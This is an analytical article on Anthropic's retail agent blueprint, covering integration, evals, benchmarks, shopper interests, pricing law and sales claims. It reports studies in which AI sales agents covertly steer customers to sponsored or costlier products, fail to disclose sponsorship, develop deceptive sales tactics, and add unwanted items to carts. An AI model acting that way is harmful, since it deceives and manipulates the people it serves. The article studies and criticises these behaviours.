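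### The layer between the agent and the store

Most of the code a retailer still has to write belongs in the backend interface, a fixed list of functions that the agent's tools call. The search function, for example, has to return the search engine's results in the format the agent expects. The shopping agent's interface, called StorefrontBackend, covers the catalogue, cart, customer preferences, orders, policies and delivery. The merchant agent's interface, MerchantBackend, covers sales figures, the catalogue, stock, prices and campaigns.

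A retailer doesn't have to write all of it before trying the agent. Anthropic's documentation says a pilot can implement search and product details and use placeholders for the rest, which tell the model that those functions are unavailable. If the retailer doesn't have a particular system, developers can switch off support for it, which also removes the related tools and prompt lines. For a merchant pilot, Elogic reports that the repository suggests writing the eight functions that read data and letting every attempted change fail. Staff can then check the agent's sales figures against their own before it proposes any prices.

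The Claude Code plugin writes much of this code. Its /scaffold-commerce-agent command shows developers a plan before generating a first version of the agent. They should read the plan closely, because Fetch got two different architectures from two runs. The /add-commerce-flow command adds a function and writes the first evals for it, while /author-commerce-evals builds a test suite around the retailer's own catalogue. The /review-commerce-agent command compares an existing agent with the blueprint's design and can convert chosen parts to that design.

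Stores that sell to other businesses have more to build, because all four of Anthropic's examples serve consumers. Elogic lists ten changes, including contract prices for each account, catalogues that show only what a buyer may order, minimum quantities, credit limits and approval by the buyer's company. It advises enforcing such rules in the search engine or the backend rather than in the prompt, for the same reason the blueprint enforces spending limits in code.

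### Faults that look like an empty shop

Connecting a real catalogue exposes settings that the sample data never tests. Besides the unsearchable colour attribute that hides a store's red shirts, the tutorial by commercetools warns about three settings that the developer enters when connecting the agent:

- Without a currency or country, products come back with no price.
- Without a locale, the code for a language and region, they come back with no name. The same happens if the store wrote its product names under "en" and the agent asks for "en-US".
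- Without any of the three, a search returns only an ID for each product.

None of these mistakes produces an error message, so a developer might spend a day rewriting the prompt when the fault is one missing line in a settings file.

Another fault appears only at the end of a conversation. In commercetools' system, every product needs a tax category, and the cart can't be created without one. The agent can find and recommend a tent and then fail when the customer wants to buy it, so a test that stops at the recommendation would miss the problem. A badly written extension, which is custom code that runs whenever a cart changes, can make every cart update in the project fail, including those from the ordinary website. Developers should check for both problems before they connect the agent to a live store.

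The generated code does not authenticate callers, and attempts to add authentication can fail silently. If a developer puts a guest's identifier in the field for registered customers, the system accepts the request but leaves the cart without an owner.

The tutorial's final check is that a chat message creates a real cart. Even then, commercetools calls the result a starting point that the retailer's team "reviews, tests, and owns". It says the default choices come from a single real implementation.

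### The WooCommerce, Shopify and Shopware versions

WooCommerce's version shows how much work can lie behind one small step. The agent keeps its cart under its own access token, while the customer's browser has a separate session that can't see that cart. Banerjee describes a small bridge plugin that connects them:

1. The customer clicks through to check out.
2. The plugin adds each item again, this time to the browser's cart, with the usual stock checks.
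3. It sends the customer to the store's normal checkout.
4. After the order, it empties the agent's cart and records which cart the order came from.

The record in the last step lets the agent answer later questions about delivery. Customers are always guests in this version, so the agent can look up only orders that began in a cart it built. Because of the second step, a product can also sell out between the conversation and the checkout, and the customer then finds out only at the end.

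The merchant side can propose restocks, new descriptions, price changes and scheduled sales, all of which wait for a click on an approve button. Banerjee lists three important limits:

- **No undo.** To reverse a price cut, the manager has to ask for a new change with the old price. The agent may refuse or get the old price wrong.
- **No durable record.** The conversation is the only log, and restarting the program erases it. WooCommerce's own records list each change under the owner of the access key, without mentioning the agent.
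- **No authentication.** The code doesn't check who is using it.

The first two gaps weaken the approval step, because a manager who regrets a change may be unable to find out what the agent did or undo it. A retailer could close both gaps by saving the old value, the new value and the approver's name with every change. WooCommerce describes the code as an experiment it does not officially maintain, and advises retailers to try it on a copy of their store first.

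Shopify published its version within 48 hours of the launch, according to *Digital Insights #11* (Schilling, 2026). The shopping agent reaches a store's live catalogue through a shared commerce protocol and lets customers sign in with their Shopify shopping accounts. The merchant agent uses the same interface as other Shopify administration software. Elogic adds that the demo takes its name, logo and colours from the store, and that Shopify also offers a ready-made agent for merchants who don't want to write code.

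Shopware runs the blueprint's code unchanged and keeps its additions in a separate layer, which makes later versions of the blueprint easier to adopt. Schilling calls both companies' versions prototypes, and Shopware labels its own a preview. Its merchant agent can't report conversion rates because the store software doesn't measure traffic, and it leaves out marketing campaigns. It comes with 107 evals, which give some idea of how much testing an agent needs.

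### Starting an eval in the middle of a conversation

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so its output depends only on the text it receives and on chance. Shazal and Koen use this to simplify testing. A developer writes the history that the test needs, adds one new message and lets the agent continue, without having to play the conversation from the start. The test grades the outcome, which is the final cart or staged change and what the user sees on the screen. The agent's steps don't affect the grade, because an agent that checks the stock before the price may do just as well as one that checks the price first.

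Test cases should start with a messy session history. Shazal and Koen find that most test suites start too many cases from a clean state, and every version of the agent passes those cases. A better test of shopping for a sleeping bag might begin after three searches, one rejected product and a budget cut from $300 to $200.

Every test case also needs an opposite. If a suite tests only whether the agent refuses to reveal another customer's order, an agent that refuses every question about orders will pass. Adding a case in which customers ask about their own orders catches this fault. Likewise, a case where the agent should ask a question needs a matching case where it should act without asking.

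As an example of a difficult request, Shazal and Koen describe a manager who asks whether there is enough stock for a 15% markdown. Suppose the store has 120 tents and sells 20 a week. The next delivery is six weeks away, and a similar discount last year raised sales by half. If this one did the same, the store would sell 30 tents a week and run out after four weeks, two weeks before the delivery.

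| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Stages a price of $170 and warns that stock will run out after about four weeks | Pass |
| Stages a price of $170 and says nothing about stock | Fail |
| Gives the warning but stages no price | Fail |
| Says there is enough stock, because 120 covers six weeks at the current rate of sales | Fail |

A test written by the pricing team alone could pass the second row, and one written by the stock team could pass the third. Staging a change does no harm even if a manager wanted only an answer, because the change needs approval. An opposite case could ask how the tent sold during last year's discount, which the agent should answer without staging anything.

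### How many cases are enough

Shazal and Koen suggest starting with 50 to 100 cases for each user flow, such as returns or product search. They recommend writing them with staff from customer care, legal and other departments who have seen real failures. That number is enough to catch a serious decline but not a small one. If an agent passes a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of that share is

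√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a pass rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 50 cases and 6 with 100. Running two versions of the agent on the same cases measures the difference between them more precisely, but a change of one or two points would still mean little.

If an agent makes no safety mistakes in 100 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be 30,000 failures in a million conversations, which is another reason to put the most important limits in code.

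Elogic reports that Shopware tests each new version against 107 cases, 64 for the shopping agent and 43 for the merchant agent. The version must pass every safety case and at least 90% of the core cases, read at least 80% of its input from the cache, and stay under 10 cents per turn for shopping or 30 cents for merchants. The separate cache requirement is needed because the cost limit is loose. With a broken cache, the camping conversation in the earlier estimate would cost about 9 cents per reply on Sonnet 5.5, which is still under the shopping limit.

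At first, the merchant agent passed 23 of the 38 cases that run with each code change. After Shopware added rules to the prompt, it passed 34, or 89%. Elogic concludes that a first score near 60% is normal, but one project is weak evidence.

### For and against simulated customers

Shazal and Koen advise against measuring quality by having a second model play the customer through a whole conversation. Both models vary from run to run, so the retailer needs more conversations to get a reliable score. Each conversation also costs more and is harder to grade, and when one goes wrong, it is difficult to tell which model caused the problem.

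Simulated customers are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had simulators and people use the same agent on 165 retail and airline service tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review of such research, reports that the comparison covered 31 simulators and 451 people, and that many simulators created an "easy mode" by being too polite and forgiving. The review also reports that *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used tasks from the same collection, found that simulators imitated some demographic and dialect groups more accurately than others. A store that relied on simulators could overlook customers whom its agent serves badly.

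Unlike simulated customers, constructed histories can't show whether the agent's own questions would have led to a useful conversation, because the developer has already written the earlier replies. An agent might handle every prepared situation well and yet create worse ones itself. Shazal and Koen accept simulated customers as a way to discover such problems, which developers then turn into fixed cases. Scripted answers are a compromise in which the harness gives a set reply whenever the agent asks about a certain topic. The agent still has to ask, but the customer's answers never vary.

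### One agent, many teams

In a large company, separate teams run search, pricing, checkout and customer care, and each will want to change the agent. Ordinary software has boundaries that protect one team's code from another's, but in an agent, the pricing team's new instructions enter the same context as the checkout rules and can change how the model follows those rules.

Shazal and Koen give every tool and skill a single owner, usually the team that runs the system behind it. One central team owns the shared part of the prompt. A team that changes a skill also supplies test cases, including some requests that could belong to either that skill or a neighbouring one. In the blueprint, the request to "run a sale on winter coats" would be a natural test case of this kind, since it could belong to either pricing or campaigns.

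Running every test on every change would be too slow and expensive, so for each proposed change the system runs all the safety cases, the most common requests and any cases that involve the changed part. A change to the shared prompt requires the full suite because that prompt affects every conversation. The full suite also runs every night and before each release.

The retailer releases new versions first to a small group of customers, known as a canary cohort. It also keeps a switch that turns off one skill without a new release, so that a fault in the returns skill, for example, doesn't force it to shut down the whole agent. Before busy periods, the retailer stops making changes to the agent and its other software.

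### Scores on independent tests

Published benchmarks suggest which kinds of mistakes a retailer should test for. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), Du, Li and Zhang of the online marketplace Shopee gave seven models 662 tasks in a catalogue of 3.7 million Amazon products. Each task had about ten requirements. On average, six were in the customer's opening message, two were in a profile that the agent had to look up, and two came out only if the agent asked the right question. An agent succeeded if it recommended the target product or another that met every requirement.

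Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 57.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 47.0%. GPT-5.4 met 81% of the individual requirements, but missing one was usually enough to fail a task. It met 88% of the requirements in the opening message and only about 70% of those in the profile or the follow-up answers. Nearly every model read the profile, so the main difficulty was using the information in it. The blueprint puts important memories directly in the context, which saves a lookup but may not solve this problem. Shazal and Koen rightly want memory tests to check that a stored fact changed the answer.

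The seven models also had trouble inferring unstated requirements. Their average accuracy fell from 52% when the opening message left at most one requirement implicit to 27% when it left three or more implicit. Adding plainly stated requirements had no such effect.

Buying several things together adds other kinds of error. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 291 baskets with budgets and coupons in a simulated store run by researchers at JD.com, the Chinese retailer. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 61.2% of the tasks. With its reasoning turned off, it completed 14.4%, largely because it found the best legal coupons in only 39% of cases instead of 94%. A retailer that lowers the reasoning setting to save time should therefore test discounts first. It could also avoid much of the risk by having its promotion system choose the coupons. Even with reasoning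 on, GPT-5.5's baskets met all the customer's needs only 84% of the time.

Agents can also put too much in the cart. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) ran eight freely downloadable models through 100 shopping trials each. The models produced exactly the right cart in 30 to 57% of trials. The weakest, Qwen3-30B, often ran out of turns before finishing, while Qwen3.5-35B found more of the right products but tended to add unwanted ones. A customer may miss an extra item at checkout, so evals should check for unwanted items as well as unfinished carts.

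Newer models do much better on basic requirements. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on 169 cases based on real shopping requests. The models received a dated conversation and a set of product records, so they didn't need to search. Some requests had expired, such as one for a gift needed by a date that had passed. "Core" criteria covered what a reply must do, and "excellence" criteria covered especially helpful comparisons and advice.

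| Model | Core criteria met | Excellence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 39.8% |

These are shares of individual criteria, so they can't be compared with the shares of completed tasks in the three benchmarks above. The excellence criteria describe unusually good replies, so a low score on them doesn't mean the advice was wrong. The core failures are more worrying. Most came from claims that the product records didn't support, or from assurances that a product would suit the customer when the records didn't show whether it would. The blueprint's checks on product IDs and prices would catch neither, because both occur in ordinary sentences.

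Older results from the open web are less useful for predicting how a store's own agent will perform. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested shopping systems from 2025, and the best met only about 38% of customers' preferences in the easiest type of task. Roughly a quarter of ChatGPT Search's recommendations had links that were dead or led to something other than a product page. A store's own agent gets its products from the store's server, so it doesn't have to guess web addresses. Tests on live websites also mix the agent's faults with those of the sites, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out.

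These benchmarks used their own prompts and tools instead of the blueprint's, and none included Sonnet 5 or 5.5. They are more useful as a source of test cases than as a forecast of how a retailer's agent will score.

### Tests of running a store

Three benchmarks come closer to the merchant agent's work, although in all of them the model runs a simulated store and nobody approves its decisions. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models choose products, set prices and manage cash for a simulated year. The best combination of model and agent software, which used Qwen3.7-Max, ended with 27.3% of the average assets of three people who had no experience in online retail. A simple fixed-rule program beat six of the sixteen combinations. Some of the people's lead may reflect effort, since they used their tools about 8,300 times and most of the models used theirs fewer than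 2,000 times.

A retailer that evaluates an agent by profit alone can miss poor judgement. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 100,000 yuan each and a year to trade, with about a quarter of the suppliers acting fraudulently. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most by far, finishing with 1.43 million yuan on average, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

In *StoreBench* (2026), a simple rule for deciding what needs attention scored 0.77 on running a store in steady conditions, compared with 0.54 for a human expert and 0.58 for Claude Opus. Over a full simulated year, with more reasoning and different agent software, most of the models did much better than the rule. Retailers already have such rules, such as reordering when stock falls below two weeks of sales. Before paying for a merchant agent to plan restocks, a retailer could compare the agent with its existing rule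 on last year's data.

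## Whose interests a retailer's shopping agent serves

An agent that does well on all these tests can still sell a family a more expensive tent than they need. Anthropic promotes the blueprint to retailers with the phrase "Bigger baskets on your storefront", but shoppers don't always want a larger order.

### Three possible loyalties

Suppose a store has two tents that would suit a family equally well, one at $180 and one at $240, and it earns more on the $240 tent. A rival sells the cheaper tent for $150. An agent that works for the shopper would point to the rival, while one that works only for the store would recommend the $240 tent and not mention the $180 one. An agent can also work for the store but owe the shopper certain duties. It would sell only the store's goods and could make a case for the $240 tent, but it couldn't lie about either tent, hide the cheaper one from a shopper who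 asked for it, or pressure the shopper to decide.

In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum (2026) contrasts a "buyer-aligned" adviser with a "merchant-aligned" seller and argues that a trustworthy store agent needs qualities of both. He defines a successful sales reply as one that names the product that fits best, or recommends buying nothing if none fits.

The blueprint's shopping agent works for the retailer, which chooses it, pays for it and writes its instructions. The agent must take prices, stock and terms from the store's records, leave placing the order to the customer, and avoid what Anthropic calls "manipulative upsell patterns". An upsell is an attempt to sell a customer a more expensive product or an extra one. If two tents would suit a customer, these duties don't require the agent to mention the cheaper one.

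### The case for worrying

The worry about such an agent has three premises:

1. The retailer writes the agent's instructions, ranks the search results it works from, and judges it by sales.
2. Where the interests of store and shopper part, an agent shaped in this way will tend to favour the store.
3. The shopper can't easily see this happening.

If all three are true, many people will buy things they would have turned down with better information, and most will never find out.

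The first premise largely describes the design. The retailer owns the prompt and the search engine, and Anthropic's announcement opens with cart sizes and completed purchases. Judging an agent by sales can cause harm that nobody intended. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes AI sellers that developed manipulative and deceptive tactics when their negotiating strategies evolved under selection for sale price alone. A retailer that tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest cart value does something similar on a small scale, because it will keep a pushy prompt if pushiness raises that value.

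Retailers can reply that they depend on repeat customers. A customer who regrets a purchase may return it and shop elsewhere next time, and Shazal and Koen mention retention alongside cart size as a measure of success. Some shoppers also resist pressure. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared real and simulated customers at the same points in sales conversations. After the seller pressed for a decision, 18.9% of the real customers and 10.7% of the simulated ones resisted. This supports the retailers' case, but it also means a retailer who tunes an agent on simulated customers will overestimate how well pressure works.

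Repeat business protects shoppers only from bad purchases they notice. The family with the $240 tent has a good tent and no reason to complain. The effect is also slow, because a retailer sees cart value the same day but may not see a lost customer in its figures for months. A retailer that plans to rely on repeat business should at least judge its agent by sales after returns and by how many customers come back.

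### Experiments on steering

The second premise has good experimental support, at least for models instructed to sell. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested that they favor sponsoring airlines, whose flights cost nearly twice as much as an equivalent alternative. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

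When a customer asked to book with a particular airline, Grok 4.1 brought up a sponsored alternative every time. GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored service that would probably harm the customer, such as a predatory loan, 71% of the time.

Tannenbaum tested how a sales role affects GPT-5 nano, using five invented product scenarios. The model proposed a concrete next step in all five when given sales instructions, compared with two when acting as an ordinary assistant. In both roles, it clearly chose the right product in only three. Some replies also contained offers that nothing in the scenario supported. These results fit the pattern, but five scenarios are far too few to establish a rate.

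Anthropic's answer to the second premise is that businesses have limited control over how Claude treats users. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how its models should behave. It lets a business restrict Claude to the business's own products and tasks, but not turn Claude against the people it is serving. Whatever the business's instructions, Claude should not deceive users, including by creating a false impression through selective framing. The constitution also rules out manipulation, such as creating false urgency. Businesses separately agree to a usage policy that bans fraud and deceptive practices.

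The constitution guides training, so it makes some behaviour less likely but doesn't block it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the sponsor less often than most models, and with extended reasoning it never recommended the expensive flight to well-off customers. But it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time, and a customer would surely want to know about the sponsorship. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 before it published the constitution, and newer models may do better, but a retailer would have to test this.

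### What shoppers notice

The best evidence on the third premise comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search engine and others chatted with one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

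| How the store promoted sponsored books | Shoppers who chose one | Accuracy at naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

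Accuracy here means the share of the books a shopper named as promoted that really were promoted. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero. When the model was told to persuade and shoppers were not warned, fewer than one in four shoppers noticed any bias. The five models were about equally persuasive. The labels made little difference to what people chose.

The models rarely made false claims, so a check on prices and facts would catch almost none of their persuasion. They praised the sponsored books, but successful promotion was most closely associated with adding caveats to the other books and describing them without enthusiasm. Salvi and colleagues did not vary the techniques themselves, so this link may not be causal.

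The experiment shows that an agent can redirect shoppers' choices, but not that shoppers lose by it. The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, nobody spent their own money, and people were as willing to keep a book the agent had pushed as one they had found by searching. The loss would be clearer if an agent steered a shopper to a tent that cost $60 more than an equally good one. In the neutral chat, where the models had no instruction to persuade, they described sponsored and other books in nearly the same way, so most of the steering came from the prompt. A retailer that never tells its agent to push particular products therefore has much less to worry about.

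Shoppers can also protect themselves, at least in the flight test. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test with twelve models and found that a user request for a table, about thirty tokens long, nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. The rate fell by a factor of 47 on average for ten open-source models and to zero for two from OpenAI. The blueprint's screen elements already include a comparison table, with prices from the store's server. Showing it whenever two products meet the customer's needs might have a similar effect.

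### Consumer law and the comparison with sales staff

Consumer law offers shoppers some protection even from tactics they don't notice. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. According to Wu and colleagues, the commission has applied it to false claims, hidden fees, and rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments. It has also condemned repeated prompts that wear people down. The law applies equally whether a store uses these methods through an agent or on a web page.

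The law is mainly about deception, so a store may recommend the more profitable of two tents as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about them. Regulators also need evidence, but the retailer has the transcripts, and a customer who sees one conversation can't tell that the agent gave a thousand other customers the same slanted advice.

Another reply is that human sales staff have the same conflict of interest. An assistant on commission would also rather sell the $240 tent. Shoppers know this and allow for it, and they can do the same with an agent that clearly belongs to the store. This is a fair point against demanding complete neutrality from a store's agent, but it doesn't show that the agent is harmless. One new line in a prompt can change the advice to every customer overnight, and, unlike a shop assistant, an agent can remember a million people's preferences. But a retailer can also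 test an agent on hundreds of awkward cases before releasing it and search every conversation afterwards, which it can't do with its staff. An agent could therefore give more honest advice than the average salesperson, if the retailer wants it to.

### Four hard cases

In the earlier example of the two tents, a customer asks for a family tent under $250, and both qualify. If the agent shows only the $240 tent, the checks in the code would not catch the omission, because the product and price are real. Calling that tent the best value would probably break Anthropic's rule on selective framing, but the agent might be able to call it a good tent, which is true, without breaking the rule. The simplest safeguard is to show both tents with their prices and let the agent explain why someone might pay more.

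Next, the customer asks whether a rival sells the tent for less. The blueprint's agent has no standard tool for looking at other stores, so it should say that it can't check. The retailer may reasonably tell the agent not to discuss competitors. Under the constitution, Claude should still say that it can't help with the question, so that the customer knows to look elsewhere. It shouldn't claim that the store has the lowest price when nobody has checked. If the store matches rivals' prices, the agent can find this in the store's policies and should mention it, even though the store may earn less from that order.

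Add-ons are harder because many of them are useful. A camping stove needs fuel, so suggesting a canister is good service. But the agent could use the same words, "customers often add this," to make an unhelpful suggestion, such as waterproofing spray for a tent the manufacturer has already treated. A reasonable test is whether the customer would still want the item after hearing everything the store knows about it. Since the agent can add items without asking, a customer who doesn't check the cart may pay for the spray.

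In the last case, the agent's memory records that a customer rarely resists a discount. Privacy law aside, telling her about a real sale on something she wants would help both her and the store. The store could also use the note to offer her discounts on things she doesn't need, or to hold back a discount until she hesitates. A rule about which facts to keep can't separate the good uses from the bad ones, because they all rely on the same fact. A retailer could avoid the problem by setting the validator that checks each memory to reject notes about a customer's weaknesses but still accept sizes and tastes.

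Even then, the store could learn a good deal from the conversation itself. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a model shop for headphones on behalf of consumers, using only descriptions of them that gave no budget. A second model read the conversations and estimated the most each consumer would pay. On average, its estimates rose dollar for dollar with the amounts the descriptions were meant to represent, which ranged from $50 to $500, and the average error was $48. The consumers were invented and clearly described, and real people are probably harder to read. But a customer of the blueprint's agent talks to the store directly, so the store could guess what she would pay without a saved note.

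### The guardrail against manipulative upselling

Anthropic says in its announcement that the agent avoids manipulative upselling, but this guardrail is most likely an instruction in the system prompt or a skill, rather than a rule enforced in code. The claim appears in the same sentence as the guardrails on prices and products, so a reader could easily assume that code enforces all of them. The rules that Shazal and Koen describe as enforced in code cover approvals, product IDs, quantity limits and text from outsiders, but not upselling. Nor is upselling among the five controls that Jiang lists from the repository's safety document. An instruction works only as reliably as the model follows it, and the retailer, which owns its copy, can delete it.

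The code blocks some crude tricks, so the agent can't show a product card with an invented discount, exceed a purchase limit or place the order itself. But the agent can still write that a tent "won't last long at this price", mention a cheaper one only in passing, or recommend an unnecessary warranty.

Code can't fully determine whether a suggestion is manipulative, because that depends on the customer's needs and on what the agent leaves out, but it can do more than the blueprint appears to. The harness could add an item only after the customer has asked for it or clicked to accept it. It could also log each time the agent left out a cheaper search result that met the customer's stated needs. Evals could use the stove and the tent together to test whether the agent suggests the fuel and leaves out the spray.

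*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a company-affiliated study of sales agents on working websites, describes stricter supervision. The instructions for both AI agents prohibited false scarcity, false urgency, invented discounts and fake reviews, and a filter checked for the same tactics. Human auditors, who didn't know which agent they were reading, reviewed 2,000 conversations from each and every conversation that drew a complaint. An agent had to stop working on a site if it made unauthorised offers in more than 0.1% of conversations. A small store couldn't afford an audit of that size, but someone could read fifty conversations a week, chosen at random from those in which the agent added to the order.

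### Advertising at Amazon and in the blueprint

Amazon has made advertising part of its shopping assistant. Modern Retail's *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant is gaining traction* (2026) describes sponsored prompts, which Amazon introduced in November 2025. They appear as suggested questions in search results and on product pages. Someone looking at running shoes might see a question about one brand, and clicking it opens a conversation with the assistant. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said nearly 20% of the shoppers who click go on to talk about the brand. He expects conversations to offer many chances to show products, "many of which will be organic and some of which will be sponsored". Amazon has a strong reason to bring advertisements into the chat, because its advertising sales were $17.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

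Anthropic says on its sales page that there is "no advertising or paid placement of Claude in any agent you build". This may mean that Anthropic places no advertisements in these agents, or only that it doesn't use them to promote Claude. Anthropic has made a clearer promise about conversations with Claude itself. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises it as no sponsored links beside the conversations, no advertiser influence on the replies, and no unrequested product placements. That promise doesn't obviously extend to an agent that a store runs under its own name.

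Under either reading, the statement limits Anthropic but not the retailer. PYMNTS reports that the blueprint contains no advertising layer and leaves advertising to the retailer's own systems. The retailer can add it without changing the agent. If a brand pays for a higher position, the store's search engine ranks its tent higher, and the agent receives the list in that order.

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, putting sponsored books first had little effect by itself. But the software chose the sponsored books from the best matches for each search, so promotion never pushed a better match off the list. A store whose search tool returns only five products, though, could leave out the cheapest suitable tent.

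Disclosure can fail in the same place. If developers trim the search results and drop the field that labels a product as sponsored, the agent will present a paid result as its own choice. The safest approach is to keep the label in the store's records and have the server print it on the product card, as it already does with prices. The labels in the experiment changed few choices, but the law may require them.

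### Price advice and legal responsibility

The merchant agent raises a related problem when it advises on prices. It uses the store's own sales history, and a manager approves each price change, which then applies to every customer. US law has become stricter about two other practices: setting prices for individual customers and sharing pricing software with competitors.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires a store that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price to display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capital letters near the price. Each violation can cost up to $1,000. A 20% cut on last season's tents for everyone wouldn't normally trigger the rule, but a price based on what the shopping agent remembers about one customer would, and a personal discount might.

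California's law, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", which are methods that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing another business into adopting the prices it recommends. The definition probably excludes a single store with its own merchant agent, but it could include a marketplace that gives the same agent to thousands of sellers and supplies it with their rivals' prices. Each seller's freedom to reject a price would help against a charge of coercion but not collusion. Legislators in many other states have proposed or passed rules, some only for particular trades such as rental housing, so a retailer needs to check the law wherever it sells.

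The blueprint doesn't check any of this. Its price guardrails compare the size of a change with the store's limits and contain no information about state law. The documentation that noze quotes leaves compliance to the retailer. That documentation can't bind a court or a regulator, but they would probably start with the retailer anyway, because it sells the goods and approves the prices.

The same goes for what the shopping agent tells customers. Wu and colleagues point to Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer about a refund that the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer. US courts don't have to follow the ruling, but a retailer would be unwise to count on the same defence succeeding.

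## Whether shopping agents raise sales

Retailers take on this work and legal risk because they expect to sell more. Anthropic opens its launch announcement by reporting that carts grew by up to 35% at retailers whose shopping agents run on Claude, and that customers were 60% more likely to buy.

On the same day, Angela Jiang, who heads product for Anthropic's Claude platform, gave Reuters a more modest version of the claim. McLymore quotes her as saying that cart size was up "about 30–35% for one partner". So the cart figure comes from one company, and 35% is the top of its range. Anthropic published no method for either figure. It doesn't name the partner, say how many shoppers it counted or, most seriously, explain whom it compared them with.

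### Two familiar numbers

Both figures match ones that large retailers had already published. In late 2025 Amazon said that customers who used its shopping assistant, then called Rufus, were over 60% more likely to buy something on that shopping trip. Rufus ran partly on Claude Sonnet. In February 2026 Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, said that customers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend about 35% more per order than those who don't, according to Modern Retail's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others* (2026). A few days later, Curry (2026) noted in the eWeek article *Walmart* that the company had not disclosed which model Sparky uses.

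Anthropic hasn't named its sources, so the match may be a coincidence. Another partner could easily have measured a similar rise in cart size, and Walmart could be the source only if Sparky runs on Claude. If the launch figures do come from Amazon and Walmart, they compare people who used an assistant with people who didn't, and that comparison is weak evidence that the assistant made anyone buy more.

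The Reuters article includes a second 60% figure, which is easy to confuse with Anthropic's. Adobe, whose software measures traffic on retail websites, had reported in August that visitors who clicked a link in an AI service such as ChatGPT converted at a 60% higher rate than other visitors. That figure doesn't measure the effect of a store adding its own agent.

### How a 60% gap can arise with no effect

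Suppose a store's assistant has no influence on anyone. The store has two kinds of visitor: determined buyers, who purchase 16% of the time, and browsers, who purchase 4% of the time. Determined buyers have more reason to ask about sizes and delivery dates, so they make up 60% of the assistant's users but only 25% of everyone else. The conversion rates are then

users: 0.60 × 16% + 0.40 × 4% = 11.2%

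non-users: 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 4% = 7.0%

Shoppers who use the assistant are 60% more likely to buy than those who don't, even though the assistant hasn't led to any additional tent sales. The gap is a selection effect, meaning it comes from who chose to use the assistant.

More generally, let Y₁ be a shopper's chance of buying with the assistant and Y₀ the same shopper's chance without it. The gap between the two groups is the sum of two averages:

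gap = (Y₁ − Y₀ for users) + (Y₀ for users − Y₀ for non-users).

The first term is the increase that the assistant causes, which is what the retailer wants to know. The second is selection. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 4.2 percentage points. The retailer can't observe Y₀ for people who used the assistant, so its sales records alone can't separate the two terms. Selection can also make the gap understate the effect, as when most of the people who ask for help are unsure whether to buy at all.

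Cart values have the same problem. Someone planning a camping trip has more to ask an assistant than someone who needs batteries. Suppose orders that take planning average $90 and errands average $40, and that planned orders make up 60% of orders from people who use the assistant but 24% of orders from everyone else. The average order would then be $70 for users and $52 for the rest, a 35% gap, even if the assistant had no effect. Furner's examples of what Sparky helps with were a birthday party, a camping trip and meals for the week, all of which tend to require many items.

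### Signs that buyers choose the assistant

*From Scroll to Sold* (Simpson, 2026) describes data from the market research firm Sensor Tower, which tracked 60,000 American Amazon shoppers over the 2025–2026 sales season. The data show an even larger gap than Amazon's own. Sessions with Rufus converted at roughly double the rate of sessions without it, and the rate rose with the amount of interaction. People who are close to buying also have more questions, so that rise does not prove that the assistant works.

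During Amazon's Big Spring Sale, even heavy users of Rufus temporarily stopped using it, browsed for deals instead, and bought less often per visit. The same person may therefore use the assistant when they mean to buy and ignore it when they don't. If so, comparing each customer's visits with and without Rufus wouldn't remove the selection effect either. Simpson concludes that Rufus "doesn't create demand; it reveals it", but the data don't establish this, because observing shoppers can neither prove nor rule out an effect.

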